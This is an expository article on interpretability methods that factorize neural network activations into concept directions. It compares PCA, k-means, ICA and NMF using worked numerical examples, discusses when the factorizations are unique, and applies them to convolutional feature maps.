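# Matrix factorization of neural network activations for concept extraction

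## Layer activations, concept directions and factorization

Matrix factorization of neural network activations is a family of methods for studying what a trained network represents. Before a network produces an output, it turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect these lists as the rows of a matrix and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices. One holds a few recurring patterns, and the other records how much of each pattern every row contains. When the method works, people can recognize the patterns as concepts, such as a wheel, grass or a human face. Researchers began developing these methods for image classifiers around 2018 and have since applied them to language models.

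Heatmaps, an older and more common kind of explanation, mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. They show where the evidence is in the picture but not what it is. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". They factorized activations and traced the error to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

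### Layers, feature maps and the activation matrix

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes on the results. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these results, called its activation for the current input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, in a fixed order, form an activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons therefore maps each input to a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

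Cutting the network at a chosen layer splits it into a part h before the cut and a part g after it. If no connection bypasses the cut, the whole network computes f(x) = g(h(x)), so the output depends on the input only through the activation vector h(x). This is why a single layer is worth studying on its own.

Convolutional networks, for years the standard image classifiers, have layers with a spatial layout. A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. The output of a convolutional layer is a coarser grid, called a feature map, with one number per channel at each position. A channel is the output of one filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies everywhere in the image. Deep layers often have 256 or 512 channels. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) treats each grid position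 as a separate data point. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, and its channel values describe that patch.

VGG-19 is one of the networks in their experiments. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, its deepest convolutional layer produces a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, so one image yields 196 vectors of 512 numbers. Stacking the vectors from 100 images gives the activation matrix A, which has 19,600 rows and 512 columns. The order of the rows does not affect the concepts that a factorization finds, so the factorization does not use the relative positions of patches. Because these positions are recorded, a researcher can later map the results back onto the grid.

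A row can also represent something other than a grid position. Fel and colleagues take crops from images and average each crop's feature map over all positions, which gives one row per crop. In a language model, the natural row is the activation vector of one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The choice of row matters because a factorization can only find patterns in what the rows describe.

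### Single neurons and directions

The simplest way to interpret a layer is to examine its neurons one at a time. Bau and colleagues did this in 2017 with Network Dissection, a method that matches single channels to labelled visual concepts, and found some clear matches. But many neurons don't fit such labels. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron near the end of that network responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic.

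In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes, and mainly examined AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each concept, they compared the best single channel of a layer with a weighted combination of all its channels. On average, the combinations were better both at outlining a concept in an image and at detecting its presence, and for some colours they did up to four times as well. For detection, most categories of concept needed about 50 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer before performance levelled off, though scenes needed only about 15. Many channels also helped encode several unrelated concepts.

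Fong and Vedaldi argue that a network cannot give every visual concept its own channel, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts. The superposition hypothesis goes further and proposes that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

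Even if concepts do not correspond to individual neurons, they may correspond to directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction, the activation vector moves further along that direction when more of the concept is present, and the whole vector is roughly the sum of these contributions.

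*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes several claims that "linear" can refer to. One is that a concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides activations with the concept from activations without it. Another is that the concept has a consistent direction, which separability does not guarantee. A third is that concept vectors add, so that the vector for a composite is the sum of the vectors for its parts. Factorization needs this additive claim because it rebuilds each activation as a sum, but most of the evidence from linear classifiers supports only separability.

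The hypothesis also does not hold for every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes up a plane, so no single direction can represent it, and a factorization would have to split it among several directions that a reader might not recognize as related. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that it never claimed the counterexample was linear.

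Whether a feature appears to be linearly represented can also depend on how a researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when classifying the piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. For factorization, it is best treated as a working assumption that may hold for some concepts in a layer but not others.

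### The factorization A ≈ ZD

Suppose the activation matrix A has n rows and p columns, one column per neuron or channel. A factorization approximates it by a product,

A ≈ ZD,

where the code Z has n rows and k columns, and the dictionary D has k rows and p columns. The number k is the rank. The user chooses it, and in the methods for image classifiers it is usually far smaller than n or p.

Each row of D is an atom. It has p entries, as an activation vector does, so it marks a direction in the same activation space, and it is a candidate concept. The entry of Z in row i and column j is the amount of atom j in activation i. Written out for a single row, the approximation is

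aᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁d₁ + zᵢ₂d₂ + … + zᵢₖdₖ.

Each row of Z contains the concept weights for one activation, so a column shows where one concept appears across the dataset. For a convolutional layer, putting a column back on the image grid produces a heatmap for that concept. In the VGG-19 example with k = 5, the code has 19,600 × 5 entries and the dictionary has 5 × 512, so about 100,000 numbers approximate about ten million activation values.

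A made-up layer with four neurons shows why atoms can be easier to interpret than neurons. If the two atoms are d₁ = (2, 0, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 1, 3), then the activation (4, 1, 3, 3) is exactly 2d₁ + d₂, and the activation (0, 2, 2, 6) is 2d₂. The third neuron is active in both cases, at 3 and at 2, so its value alone does not show which concept is present. The coefficients (2, 1) and (0, 2) show that the first concept is strongly present in the first activation and absent from the second.

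Real activations do not fit so neatly. The usual measure of the misfit is the squared reconstruction error,

‖A − ZD‖² = the sum, over every entry of the matrix, of (actual value − rebuilt value)².

If the first activation had been (4, 1, 3, 4), the same combination would have left an error of 1. The methods search for the Z and D that make the total error small.

A small error is not enough to identify concepts. With k = p, each atom could be a single neuron and Z could equal A, which would give zero error but leave the neurons as hard to interpret as before. Even with a small k, the factorization is not unique. For any invertible k × k matrix M, ZM and M⁻¹D have the same product as Z and D, but the new atoms generally point in different directions. Choosing one dictionary therefore requires extra conditions on Z and D. The algorithms (principal component analysis, k-means, non-negative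 matrix factorization and others) differ mainly in these conditions, which are guesses about what concepts are like.

### Concepts from labelled examples

Before researchers turned to factorization, they found concept directions using labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find a CAV for "striped", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped examples. Some experiments used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues then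 scored how strongly the striped direction affects the prediction "zebra".

The classifier returns a direction for any set of pictures, including a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore train each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and reject concepts whose scores are inconsistent. A CAV also picks up any features its examples happen to share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

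A deeper limitation is that someone must think of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues argue in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that there are unlimited possible concepts and that people may not choose the right ones to test. For example, an analyst who expects a basketball classifier to depend on the ball will collect pictures of balls, and may miss other concepts the classifier uses. The analyst needs a method that extracts candidate concepts from the activations.

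### ACE and what it loses

Ghorbani and colleagues built such a method, called automatic concept-based explanation (ACE). It takes images of one class, cuts each into segments of similar neighbouring pixels at three levels of detail, resizes each segment to the network's input size, and runs it through the network. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activation vectors. ACE drops segments far from the centre of their group, along with groups that come from only one or a few images, and treats each remaining group as a concept.

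When ACE was applied to Inception-V3, an image classifier, the most important concept it found for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images, and 48 contained a jersey. In a test with about 30 participants, people saw six image segments, five of which shared a concept. They picked the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to name a concept in one word, just over half of the participants on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

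But with its published settings, ACE discarded at least 86% of its image segments before it described any concepts. It segmented each of 50 images per class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which made roughly 7,250 segments per class. K-means sorted these into 25 clusters, and ACE kept only the 40 segments nearest each centre, leaving at most 1,000.

Each segment also belongs to exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows both a tyre and police lettering has to count as one or the other. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that k-means is, in the notation above, a factorization in which every row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The atoms are the cluster centres, and the explanation leaves out how far each segment is from its centre.

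*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) aims to address these losses by factorizing feature maps. Every grid position keeps its row in A, and each row can contain several concepts in different amounts. The product ZD has the same form as A, so the rest of the network can process it in place of the original activations, whereas ACE offers no easy way to get an output from its clusters. Factorization also loses information, the difference A − ZD, but researchers can measure how much that loss changes the prediction.

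### Two questions about every factor

Any factorization algorithm leaves open whether people understand each atom it returns and whether the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues treat these questions as the requirements of interpretability and fidelity, where fidelity means that the network's output stays close to the original when ZD replaces A. Fidelity tests the whole dictionary, so finding which atoms matter to a decision requires a separate importance score.

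A concept that anyone can recognize can still be unimportant to a network's prediction. ACE found asphalt in almost every image of a police van, but it was unimportant to the prediction. Someone who looked only at the image segments might well have assumed otherwise. A network may also depend on a pattern that people have no name for. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since a linear classifier may recover a feature from a layer even if nothing later in the network uses that feature.

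A dictionary's mathematical properties don't establish that it preserves the network's output or that a person can understand its atoms. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary with more atoms than the layer has dimensions. They argue that a large dictionary can have nearly perpendicular atoms and sparse coefficients without the atoms meaning anything to a person. In their experiments, standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a verbal description of an atom predicts where it is active. Zhang and colleagues add that the two requirements can conflict, because a larger k usually preserves more of the network's output but leaves a person with more atoms to tell apart.

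## How PCA, k-means, ICA and NMF divide the same activations

Principal component analysis (PCA), k-means clustering, independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) place different constraints on Z and D, as Mu explains in *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (2026). The choice of constraint can matter more than the reconstruction error, because two methods can reconstruct the same activations perfectly and still return atoms that a person would read as different concepts.

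A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose a layer has three channels and encodes two concepts, with directions d₁ = (2, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 2). Patch 1 contains one unit of d₁, patch 2 one unit of d₂, patch 3 one unit of each, and patch 4 two units of d₁. The algorithm sees only the four activation vectors and has to find two atoms. With k = 2, three of the methods give these codes:

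| Patch | Activation | PCA code | k-means code | NMF code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (2.15, 0.60) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | (1.02, −1.99) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | (3.17, −1.39) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 2, 0) | (4.31, 1.20) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

ICA is missing because it relies on the statistical distribution of the coefficients, and four patches are far too few to estimate one.

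### PCA: perpendicular directions and the smallest error

Researchers have used PCA to study neural networks since at least 1991. That year, according to Barez and colleagues, Elman used it to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

PCA minimizes ‖A − ZD‖² using atoms that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the coefficient of each atom is its dot product with the activation vector. The atoms come from the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in activation space, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The square σᵢ² is the part of A's total sum of squares that lies along vᵢ. PCA keeps the first k directions as the dictionary.

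No other factorization with k atoms has a lower squared error, a standard result that Hsu gives in the lecture *Non-negative matrix factorization*. The reason is short. Whatever the atoms are, every row of ZD lies in the space they span, which has at most k dimensions. So the best possible error depends only on the choice of that space. Take any k perpendicular unit vectors w₁, …, wₖ that span it. By Pythagoras, the error that remains after projecting A onto the space is

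‖A‖² − (c₁σ₁² + c₂σ₂² + …),

where cᵢ is the squared length of the projection of vᵢ onto the space. Each cᵢ is at most 1, and together they add up to at most k. To make the bracket as large as possible, one gives a full weight of 1 to each of the k largest σᵢ², which means choosing the space spanned by v₁, …, vₖ. What remains is the sum of the discarded σᵢ².

For the four patches, the squared singular values are about 34.3, 7.7 and 0, so the first direction captures 82% of the total and the second captures the rest. Together these directions, about (0.81, 0.53, 0.24) and (0.42, −0.23, −0.88), rebuild every patch exactly, but neither matches d₁ or d₂, the concepts used to build the example. PCA could not have returned both concepts, because its directions are always perpendicular and d₁ and d₂ have a dot product of 1.

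The mixed signs also make the code hard to read. Patch 2 has no activation in channel 1, but PCA reconstructs this zero by adding 0.83 through v₁ and subtracting 0.83 through v₂. An analyst looking only at the coefficient of v₁ would conclude that patch 2 contains some of a pattern dominated by channel 1. In general, each PCA atom after v₁ corrects the reconstruction from the earlier atoms. It is the direction of greatest remaining variation, so it may add one concept while removing another.

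The example uses uncentred PCA. The more common version first subtracts the mean activation, so that the atoms capture variance around the mean. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to image classifiers. In this example, centring turns even the leading direction into a contrast, about (0.85, 0.17, −0.50), with the d₁-heavy patches at one end and the d₂-heavy ones at the other.

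PCA dictionaries have the practical advantage of being nested. Zhang and colleagues point out that raising k only adds a new direction to the existing ones, whereas NMF finds a new set of atoms each time. For the four patches, NMF's best atom at k = 1 is the same as PCA's direction, (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), because that direction has no negative entries. At k = 2, d₁ and d₂ replace this atom.

### K-means: one atom per row

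K-means leaves the dictionary D unconstrained but gives each row of Z a single 1, so the error ‖A − ZD‖² is the sum of squared distances from each activation to the centre of its cluster. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from k guessed centres, then alternates between assigning every activation to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it. Neither step can increase the error, and the procedure stops when the assignments no longer change.

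The best clustering of the four patches groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, giving centres (3, 1.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 2) and an error of 5. The first centre is a multiple of d₁, so k-means recovers that concept, but it gives patches 1 and 4 the same code even though patch 4 contains twice as much of the concept. The second centre equals d₂ plus half of d₁, because patch 3 contains both concepts and k-means assigns each patch to only one cluster. A k-means atom is an average of whole activations, so it resembles a typical patch more than a component of one.

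K-means can also stop before it finds the grouping with the lowest error. If it starts from the centres (1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1), it groups patch 1 with 2 and patch 3 with 4. The averages of these groups are the same two centres, so the algorithm stops with an error of 8. The usual remedy is to run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

### ICA: the PCA subspace with different axes

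PCA makes its coefficients uncorrelated when the data are centred. ICA imposes the stronger condition that they be statistically independent, so knowing how much of one concept a patch contains gives no information about how much of another is there. ICA's atoms need not be perpendicular in activation space.

The standard ICA procedure starts with whitening, which centres the activations, keeps the k leading principal directions, and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation. The resulting coefficients are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any rotation preserves both properties, so correlations cannot determine which rotation to choose.

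ICA finds the directions along which the whitened data are least Gaussian, because mixing independent quantities generally brings their distribution closer to a Gaussian. This holds even for a mixture of two, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many tends towards a Gaussian. For example, a concept that is absent from most patches and strong in a few has a coefficient whose distribution has a sharp peak and a long tail, while a mixture of two such concepts has a smoother distribution.

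FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, does this with a simple iteration. Write x for a whitened activation and w for a candidate direction of length 1. Each step computes

w ← average of [x · g(wᵀx)] − average of [g′(wᵀx)] · w,

where g is a smooth non-linear function such as the hyperbolic tangent and g′ is its derivative. The algorithm rescales w to length 1 and repeats until w stops changing. It keeps each new direction perpendicular to those already found, so that together they form a rotation.

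This construction explains why ICA with k components spans exactly the same subspace as centred PCA. Let Vₖ hold the k leading principal directions and Λ the variances along them, and let R be the rotation that FastICA found. With A now standing for the centred activations, the factors are

Z = AVₖΛ^(−1/2)R and D = RᵀΛ^(1/2)Vₖᵀ.

The rotation and the rescaling cancel in the product ZD = AVₖVₖᵀ, which is the PCA reconstruction. ICA only changes the axes within the PCA subspace, so the reconstruction error is the same for both methods and cannot be used to judge which axes are better. If a rare concept adds too little variance to appear among the first k principal directions, whitening discards it and ICA's rotation cannot recover it.

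An ICA atom is a source that varies independently of the others, up to its sign and scale. This interpretation fails if two or more sources are Gaussian, since rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance produces independent Gaussians again. It also fails if the concepts are not independent, which is a serious problem for images, where wheels tend to appear with roads. In the four patches, the true amounts of d₁ and d₂ have a correlation of −0.71, so a method that requires uncorrelated coefficients could not return them. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe a more basic conflict. If an arm can be raised or lowered but not both, one position rules out the other, and the independence model does not apply.

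### NMF: only adding

NMF minimizes ‖A − ZD‖² while keeping every entry of Z and D non-negative. Unlike PCA, it has no direct formula for the solution. Hsu notes that even deciding whether an exact non-negative factorization of a given size exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. Practical algorithms start from a guess and improve it.

The best-known procedure comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It starts with positive numbers in both factors and alternates two updates:

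Z ← Z ∘ (ADᵀ) / (ZDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (ZᵀA) / (ZᵀZD)

Here ∘ and the fraction bar mean entry-by-entry multiplication and division. Both updates are gradient descent steps with a particular step size. An ordinary step for D would add a multiple of ZᵀA − ZᵀZD, the direction in which the error falls fastest. If the multiple for each entry is that entry of D divided by the matching entry of ZᵀZD, the subtracted term cancels the original D and leaves only a multiplication. Since all the numbers are non-negative, the result is too. An entry of D grows if its entry in ZᵀA is larger than its entry in ZᵀZD, shrinks if it is smaller, and stays the same when ZD equals A.

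Patch 4, with activation (4, 2, 0), provides an example of the update. With the atoms fixed at d₁ and d₂, a starting code of (1, 1) rebuilds the activation as (2, 2, 2), with an error of 8. In the first update, the numerator ADᵀ is (10, 2) and the denominator ZDDᵀ is (6, 6), so the new code is (1.67, 0.33) and the error drops to 0.89. A second update gives (1.92, 0.20) and an error of 0.20. Further updates bring the code closer to the correct (2, 0), but the coefficient of d₂ never reaches zero.

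Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error, but they may not reach the lowest possible error. The error is convex in Z when D is fixed, and in D when Z is fixed, so in each problem alone any local minimum is also a global one. The error is not convex in both together, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

Some starting points limit how far the error can fall. The updates are multiplicative, so an entry that starts at zero stays at zero. If both atoms start with a zero in channel 3, the error on the four patches cannot fall below 8. If the two atoms start out identical, with identical coefficients, the updates keep them identical, so the factorization behaves as if k were 1 and its error cannot fall below 7.7.

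According to *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, an online textbook chapter, the standard practice is to run several random starts and keep the solution with the lowest error. Another option is to build the starting point from the singular vectors of A, with their negative parts set to zero. *Non-negative matrix factorization using the R package nnmf* (Sevinç, Kontemeniotis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a different solver, alternating non-negative least squares, which repeatedly finds the best Z for the current D, then the best D for that Z. Given the correct atoms, it would find (2, 0) for patch 4 in one step. Its result still depends on the starting point because it alternates between the factors.

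Once the dictionary D is fixed, Zhang and colleagues apply it to a new image by solving for a non-negative code. Mikriukov and colleagues use the dot products of the new activations with the atoms as a shortcut. The two procedures agree for PCA, because its atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, but not for NMF. Patch 4 has dot products of 10 with d₁ and 2 with d₂, even though it contains no d₂. A map of these dot products shows how similar each patch is to an atom, but not how much of the atom is needed to rebuild the patch.

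### Why non-negative atoms tend to be parts

Lee and Seung contrast PCA, clustering and NMF. PCA represents each example using all its atoms, with positive and negative contributions that cancel, while clustering assigns each example to a single prototype. NMF falls between the two, since it can represent an example with several atoms, but only by adding them.

NMF cannot subtract, so in an exact factorization the contribution zᵢⱼdⱼ of an atom can never exceed the activation aᵢ in any channel. An atom that is positive in a channel where a patch has zero activation therefore cannot contribute to that patch. In the example, PCA's v₁ is positive in all three channels, so NMF could not use it for patches 1, 2 or 4, each of which is zero in at least one channel. An atom can contribute to many patches only if it is zero in every channel where any of them is zero, which pushes the atoms towards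 the components that patches have in common.

The idea that NMF finds parts became popular through Lee and Seung's 1999 experiment on photographs of faces, in which it found noses, ears and eyes. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test on 13,232 photographs of 101 × 101 pixels with k = 49. After 5,000 rounds of the multiplicative updates, the atoms again showed parts of faces. The rows in that test were raw pixels, and the faces were in roughly the same position in each photograph, so an atom could represent a nose by being bright in one place. The rows of an activation matrix are channel values, so a "part" is a group of channels that are active together. Such a group may correspond to a visible part of an object, but it could equally correspond to a texture or a colour.

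The non-negativity constraint also limits where NMF can be used. A product of non-negative matrices has no negative entries, so the closest it can come to an activation of −3 is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9 however large k is. Zhang and colleagues justify NMF by noting that most recent convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After a ReLU, the activations are non-negative and a zero can reasonably mean that a pattern is absent. Mikriukov and colleagues apply a ReLU to the activations before factorizing them, which makes NMF possible for any layer but discards whatever the network encoded in the negative values. A variant called semi-NMF keeps the negative values by allowing negative entries in the dictionary.

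### When NMF has more than one answer

On the four patches, NMF with k = 2 can recover d₁ and d₂ exactly, up to order and scale, and no other pair of non-negative atoms gives zero error. The scale is arbitrary because doubling an atom and halving its coefficients gives the same reconstruction. But this exact recovery depends on the numbers in the example.

Suppose the two concepts were (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) instead. The atoms (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5) rebuild every combination of them equally well, because

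(2, 1, 1) = 4/3 · (1.5, 0.5, 0) + 2/3 · (0, 0.5, 1.5),

and (1, 1, 2) is the same sum with the two coefficients exchanged. A patch that contained only the concept (2, 1, 1) would now appear to be a mixture, two thirds one atom and one third the other. The explanation of the network changes as well. Both original concepts activate channel 3, but only one of the replacement atoms does. Since both dictionaries have zero error, the algorithm has no reason to prefer either, and its starting point decides which one the analyst sees.

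Donoho and Stodden describe NMF as a search for a cone that contains the data and has no negative coordinates. The cone consists of all non-negative combinations of the atoms, so with two atoms it is a flat wedge. The patches (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) lie along the edges of the narrowest wedge that contains the data, and the replacement atoms lie along the edges of the widest wedge that non-negativity allows. Any wedge in between also works, so there are infinitely many possible dictionaries. In the four-patch example, the narrowest and widest wedges are the same, so only one dictionary is possible.

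An exact nonnegative factorization is unique if both the code Z and the dictionary D are separable, according to Gillis and Rajkó's *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022). For two atoms, this condition is also necessary. Z is separable if every atom has at least one row, or pure patch, that contains it and no other atom. D is separable if every atom has at least one channel in which it alone is active. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea of separability to remote sensing, where a "pure pixel" shows a single material on the ground.

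The example with d₁ and d₂ meets both conditions. Patches 1 and 2 are pure, only d₁ uses channel 1, and only d₂ uses channel 3. The concepts (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) fail because they share every channel, however many pure patches there are.

With more than two atoms, separability of both factors is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. However, Gillis and Rajkó show that a factorization cannot be unique if one concept is present in every patch where another is. Suppose every patch with a wheel also contains some road. One can then add a little of the road atom to the wheel atom and reduce the road coefficients in those patches to compensate, without changing the product or making anything negative. For the same reason, a dictionary is not unique if one atom is active in every channel that another uses. Many visual concepts occur only alongside others, so this is probably a common source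 of ambiguity in real activations.

Donoho and Stodden produced a similar effect with 256 synthetic images of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each of which could take four positions. They had proved that NMF recovers the parts of such images if every part in every position has a pixel of its own and the dataset contains all combinations. The multiplicative updates found all 16 limb positions, but the torso, which appeared in every image and so violated the conditions of the proof, left faint traces in several atoms. A background pattern that is active in all images of a class could contaminate activation atoms in the same way.

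The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability of both factors and does not require pure patches. Roughly, the rows of Z must spread widely enough over the possible combinations of concepts, with each concept absent from some rows, and the columns of D must do the same. Gillis and Rajkó note that checking the condition is NP-hard in general. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) adds that the two factors are unlikely to both satisfy it in practice. The code usually does because it contains many zeros, but the dictionary often does not. If this holds for activations, the problem is that concepts share too many channels. Making each row by averaging a feature map over a whole crop also removes many of the zeros that would otherwise restrict the atoms, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel was zero at every position.

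Methods other than NMF can also lack a unique solution. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that many existing methods do not reliably recover one canonical set of features, and calls for new methods that guarantee uniqueness. PCA gives a unique dictionary, apart from the signs of the atoms, when its singular values are distinct. However, it does so by requiring the atoms to be perpendicular, and a network's concepts may not be.

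Fu and colleagues compared two algorithms by using each to extract five topics from 1,683 news articles. An established topic model with no known guarantee of a unique answer scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method designed to give a unique answer under mild conditions separated the scandal from a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. This is only one comparison on one collection, but the theory predicts this kind of failure, in which each topic looks plausible but mixes several stories.

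The same data can also have a unique answer under one criterion and many under another. If pure patches exist, one can find them by looking for the rows of A that no non-negative combination of the other rows can reproduce (ignoring copies that differ only in scale), then use those rows as the dictionary. This method chooses the narrowest cone that contains the data. For the concepts (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), it would return the right atoms even though ordinary NMF does not determine them uniquely. If no patch were pure, it would return mixtures instead.

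## Finding objects and their parts in convolutional feature maps

Collins and colleagues' deep feature factorization applies NMF to the feature maps of several images at once and produces heatmaps that mark matching regions across the images. In photographs of elephants, for example, one atom marks the heads and another the legs. The method requires no labels for these parts, although the networks in these experiments had learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

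### From feature maps to heatmaps

The activation matrix A has one row per grid position, so n feature maps with h × w positions and c channels give n·h·w rows and c columns. The images can differ in size, because a larger image only adds rows. NMF with multiplicative updates then factors A into Z and D.

Reshaping each column of Z into the n grids gives one heatmap per image. Interpolation then enlarges each heatmap to the size of its image. With k = 5, the factorization took less than a millisecond per image on a single graphics card.

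Regions correspond across images because all the images share one dictionary. An atom is the same vector in every image, so if two patches from different photographs both have a high coefficient for it, both contain a lot of the same activation pattern. If each image were factorized separately, the atoms would differ and be in an arbitrary order, so someone would have to match them across images.

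Each row of A and Z corresponds to a position, and shuffling the rows of both matrices in the same way changes neither the error nor the dictionary. This is because the squared error is a sum over rows, and the method rebuilds each row of A using only the same row of Z. An atom that fits a wheel in the lower left of a picture will therefore fit a wheel anywhere else if the network produces similar activations for both. The drawback is that the method does not favour connected regions.

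Another layout gives each image one row, with a separate column for each channel at each position. *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2018) uses this layout and factorizes the activations together with the images' pixels. A wheel on the left and a wheel on the right fill different columns, so one atom cannot represent a wheel regardless of its position. The layout is better suited to questions about whole images and networks. For example, the activations of networks trained on less data were easier to compress into a few atoms. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), by the same researchers, uses this layout to find atoms that group images from related classes.

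### Splitting a gymnast into parts

Collins and colleagues first tested their method on iCoseg, a collection of 38 image sets in which the images in each set show the same objects on the same occasion. They chose five sets of 5 to 41 images each and outlined the object parts by hand. They then factorized the activations of VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer with k from 1 to 4.

In the pictures of a gymnast, the single atom at k = 1 covered most of her body. At k = 2, one atom covered her midsection and the other her limbs. At k = 3 the arms separated from the legs, and at k = 4 a new atom marked the beam. NMF does not force the atoms at k = 3 to subdivide those at k = 2, so Collins and colleagues took the progression as evidence that the activations form clusters within clusters. The method also separated the dome of the Taj Mahal from the rest of the building using only five photographs,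 although the Taj Mahal was not one of the network's training classes.

To compare the heatmaps with the hand-drawn outlines, they converted each heatmap into a mask by keeping the pixels at or above the 75th percentile of that atom's values across the image set. They matched atoms to parts by coverage, the share of a part's pixels that fall inside the mask. They assigned a part to an atom if the atom covered more than half of it, so one atom could have several parts.

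The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the mask and the assigned parts, divided by the number in either. If a mask has 150 pixels, a part has 100, and they share 80, the mask covers 80% of the part and the IoU is 80/170, or 47%. Unlike coverage, IoU falls when the mask extends outside the part.

For the gymnast at k = 4, one atom matched the torso and waist with an IoU of 40%, and another matched the legs with 37%. A third matched the torso, arms and head together with 33%. The torso appears twice because each atom has its own mask and the masks can overlap. The beam is clearer in the pictures than in the scores, because the matching procedure labelled its atom "background", with an IoU of 14%.

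The thresholding rule explains some of these low numbers because it marks about a quarter of all pixels for every atom, whatever the size of the part. If an atom's only assigned part fills 5% of the pixels, its IoU cannot exceed 20%, even if the heatmap peaks in the right place.

With k = 1, the method can be compared with earlier algorithms for outlining the object common to a set of images. Collins and colleagues also tried refining the coarse heatmaps with a conditional random field as a post-processing step. With this step, the method scored 76% on the elephants and 70% on the pyramids, against 75% and 57% for the best earlier algorithm. But it reached only 51% on the Taj Mahal, 52% on the gymnast and 62% on the Statue of Liberty, where the best earlier scores were all above 90%. Collins and colleagues call their results comparable to the earlier ones, which overstates how well the method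 did on these three sets.

### Larger and more varied image sets

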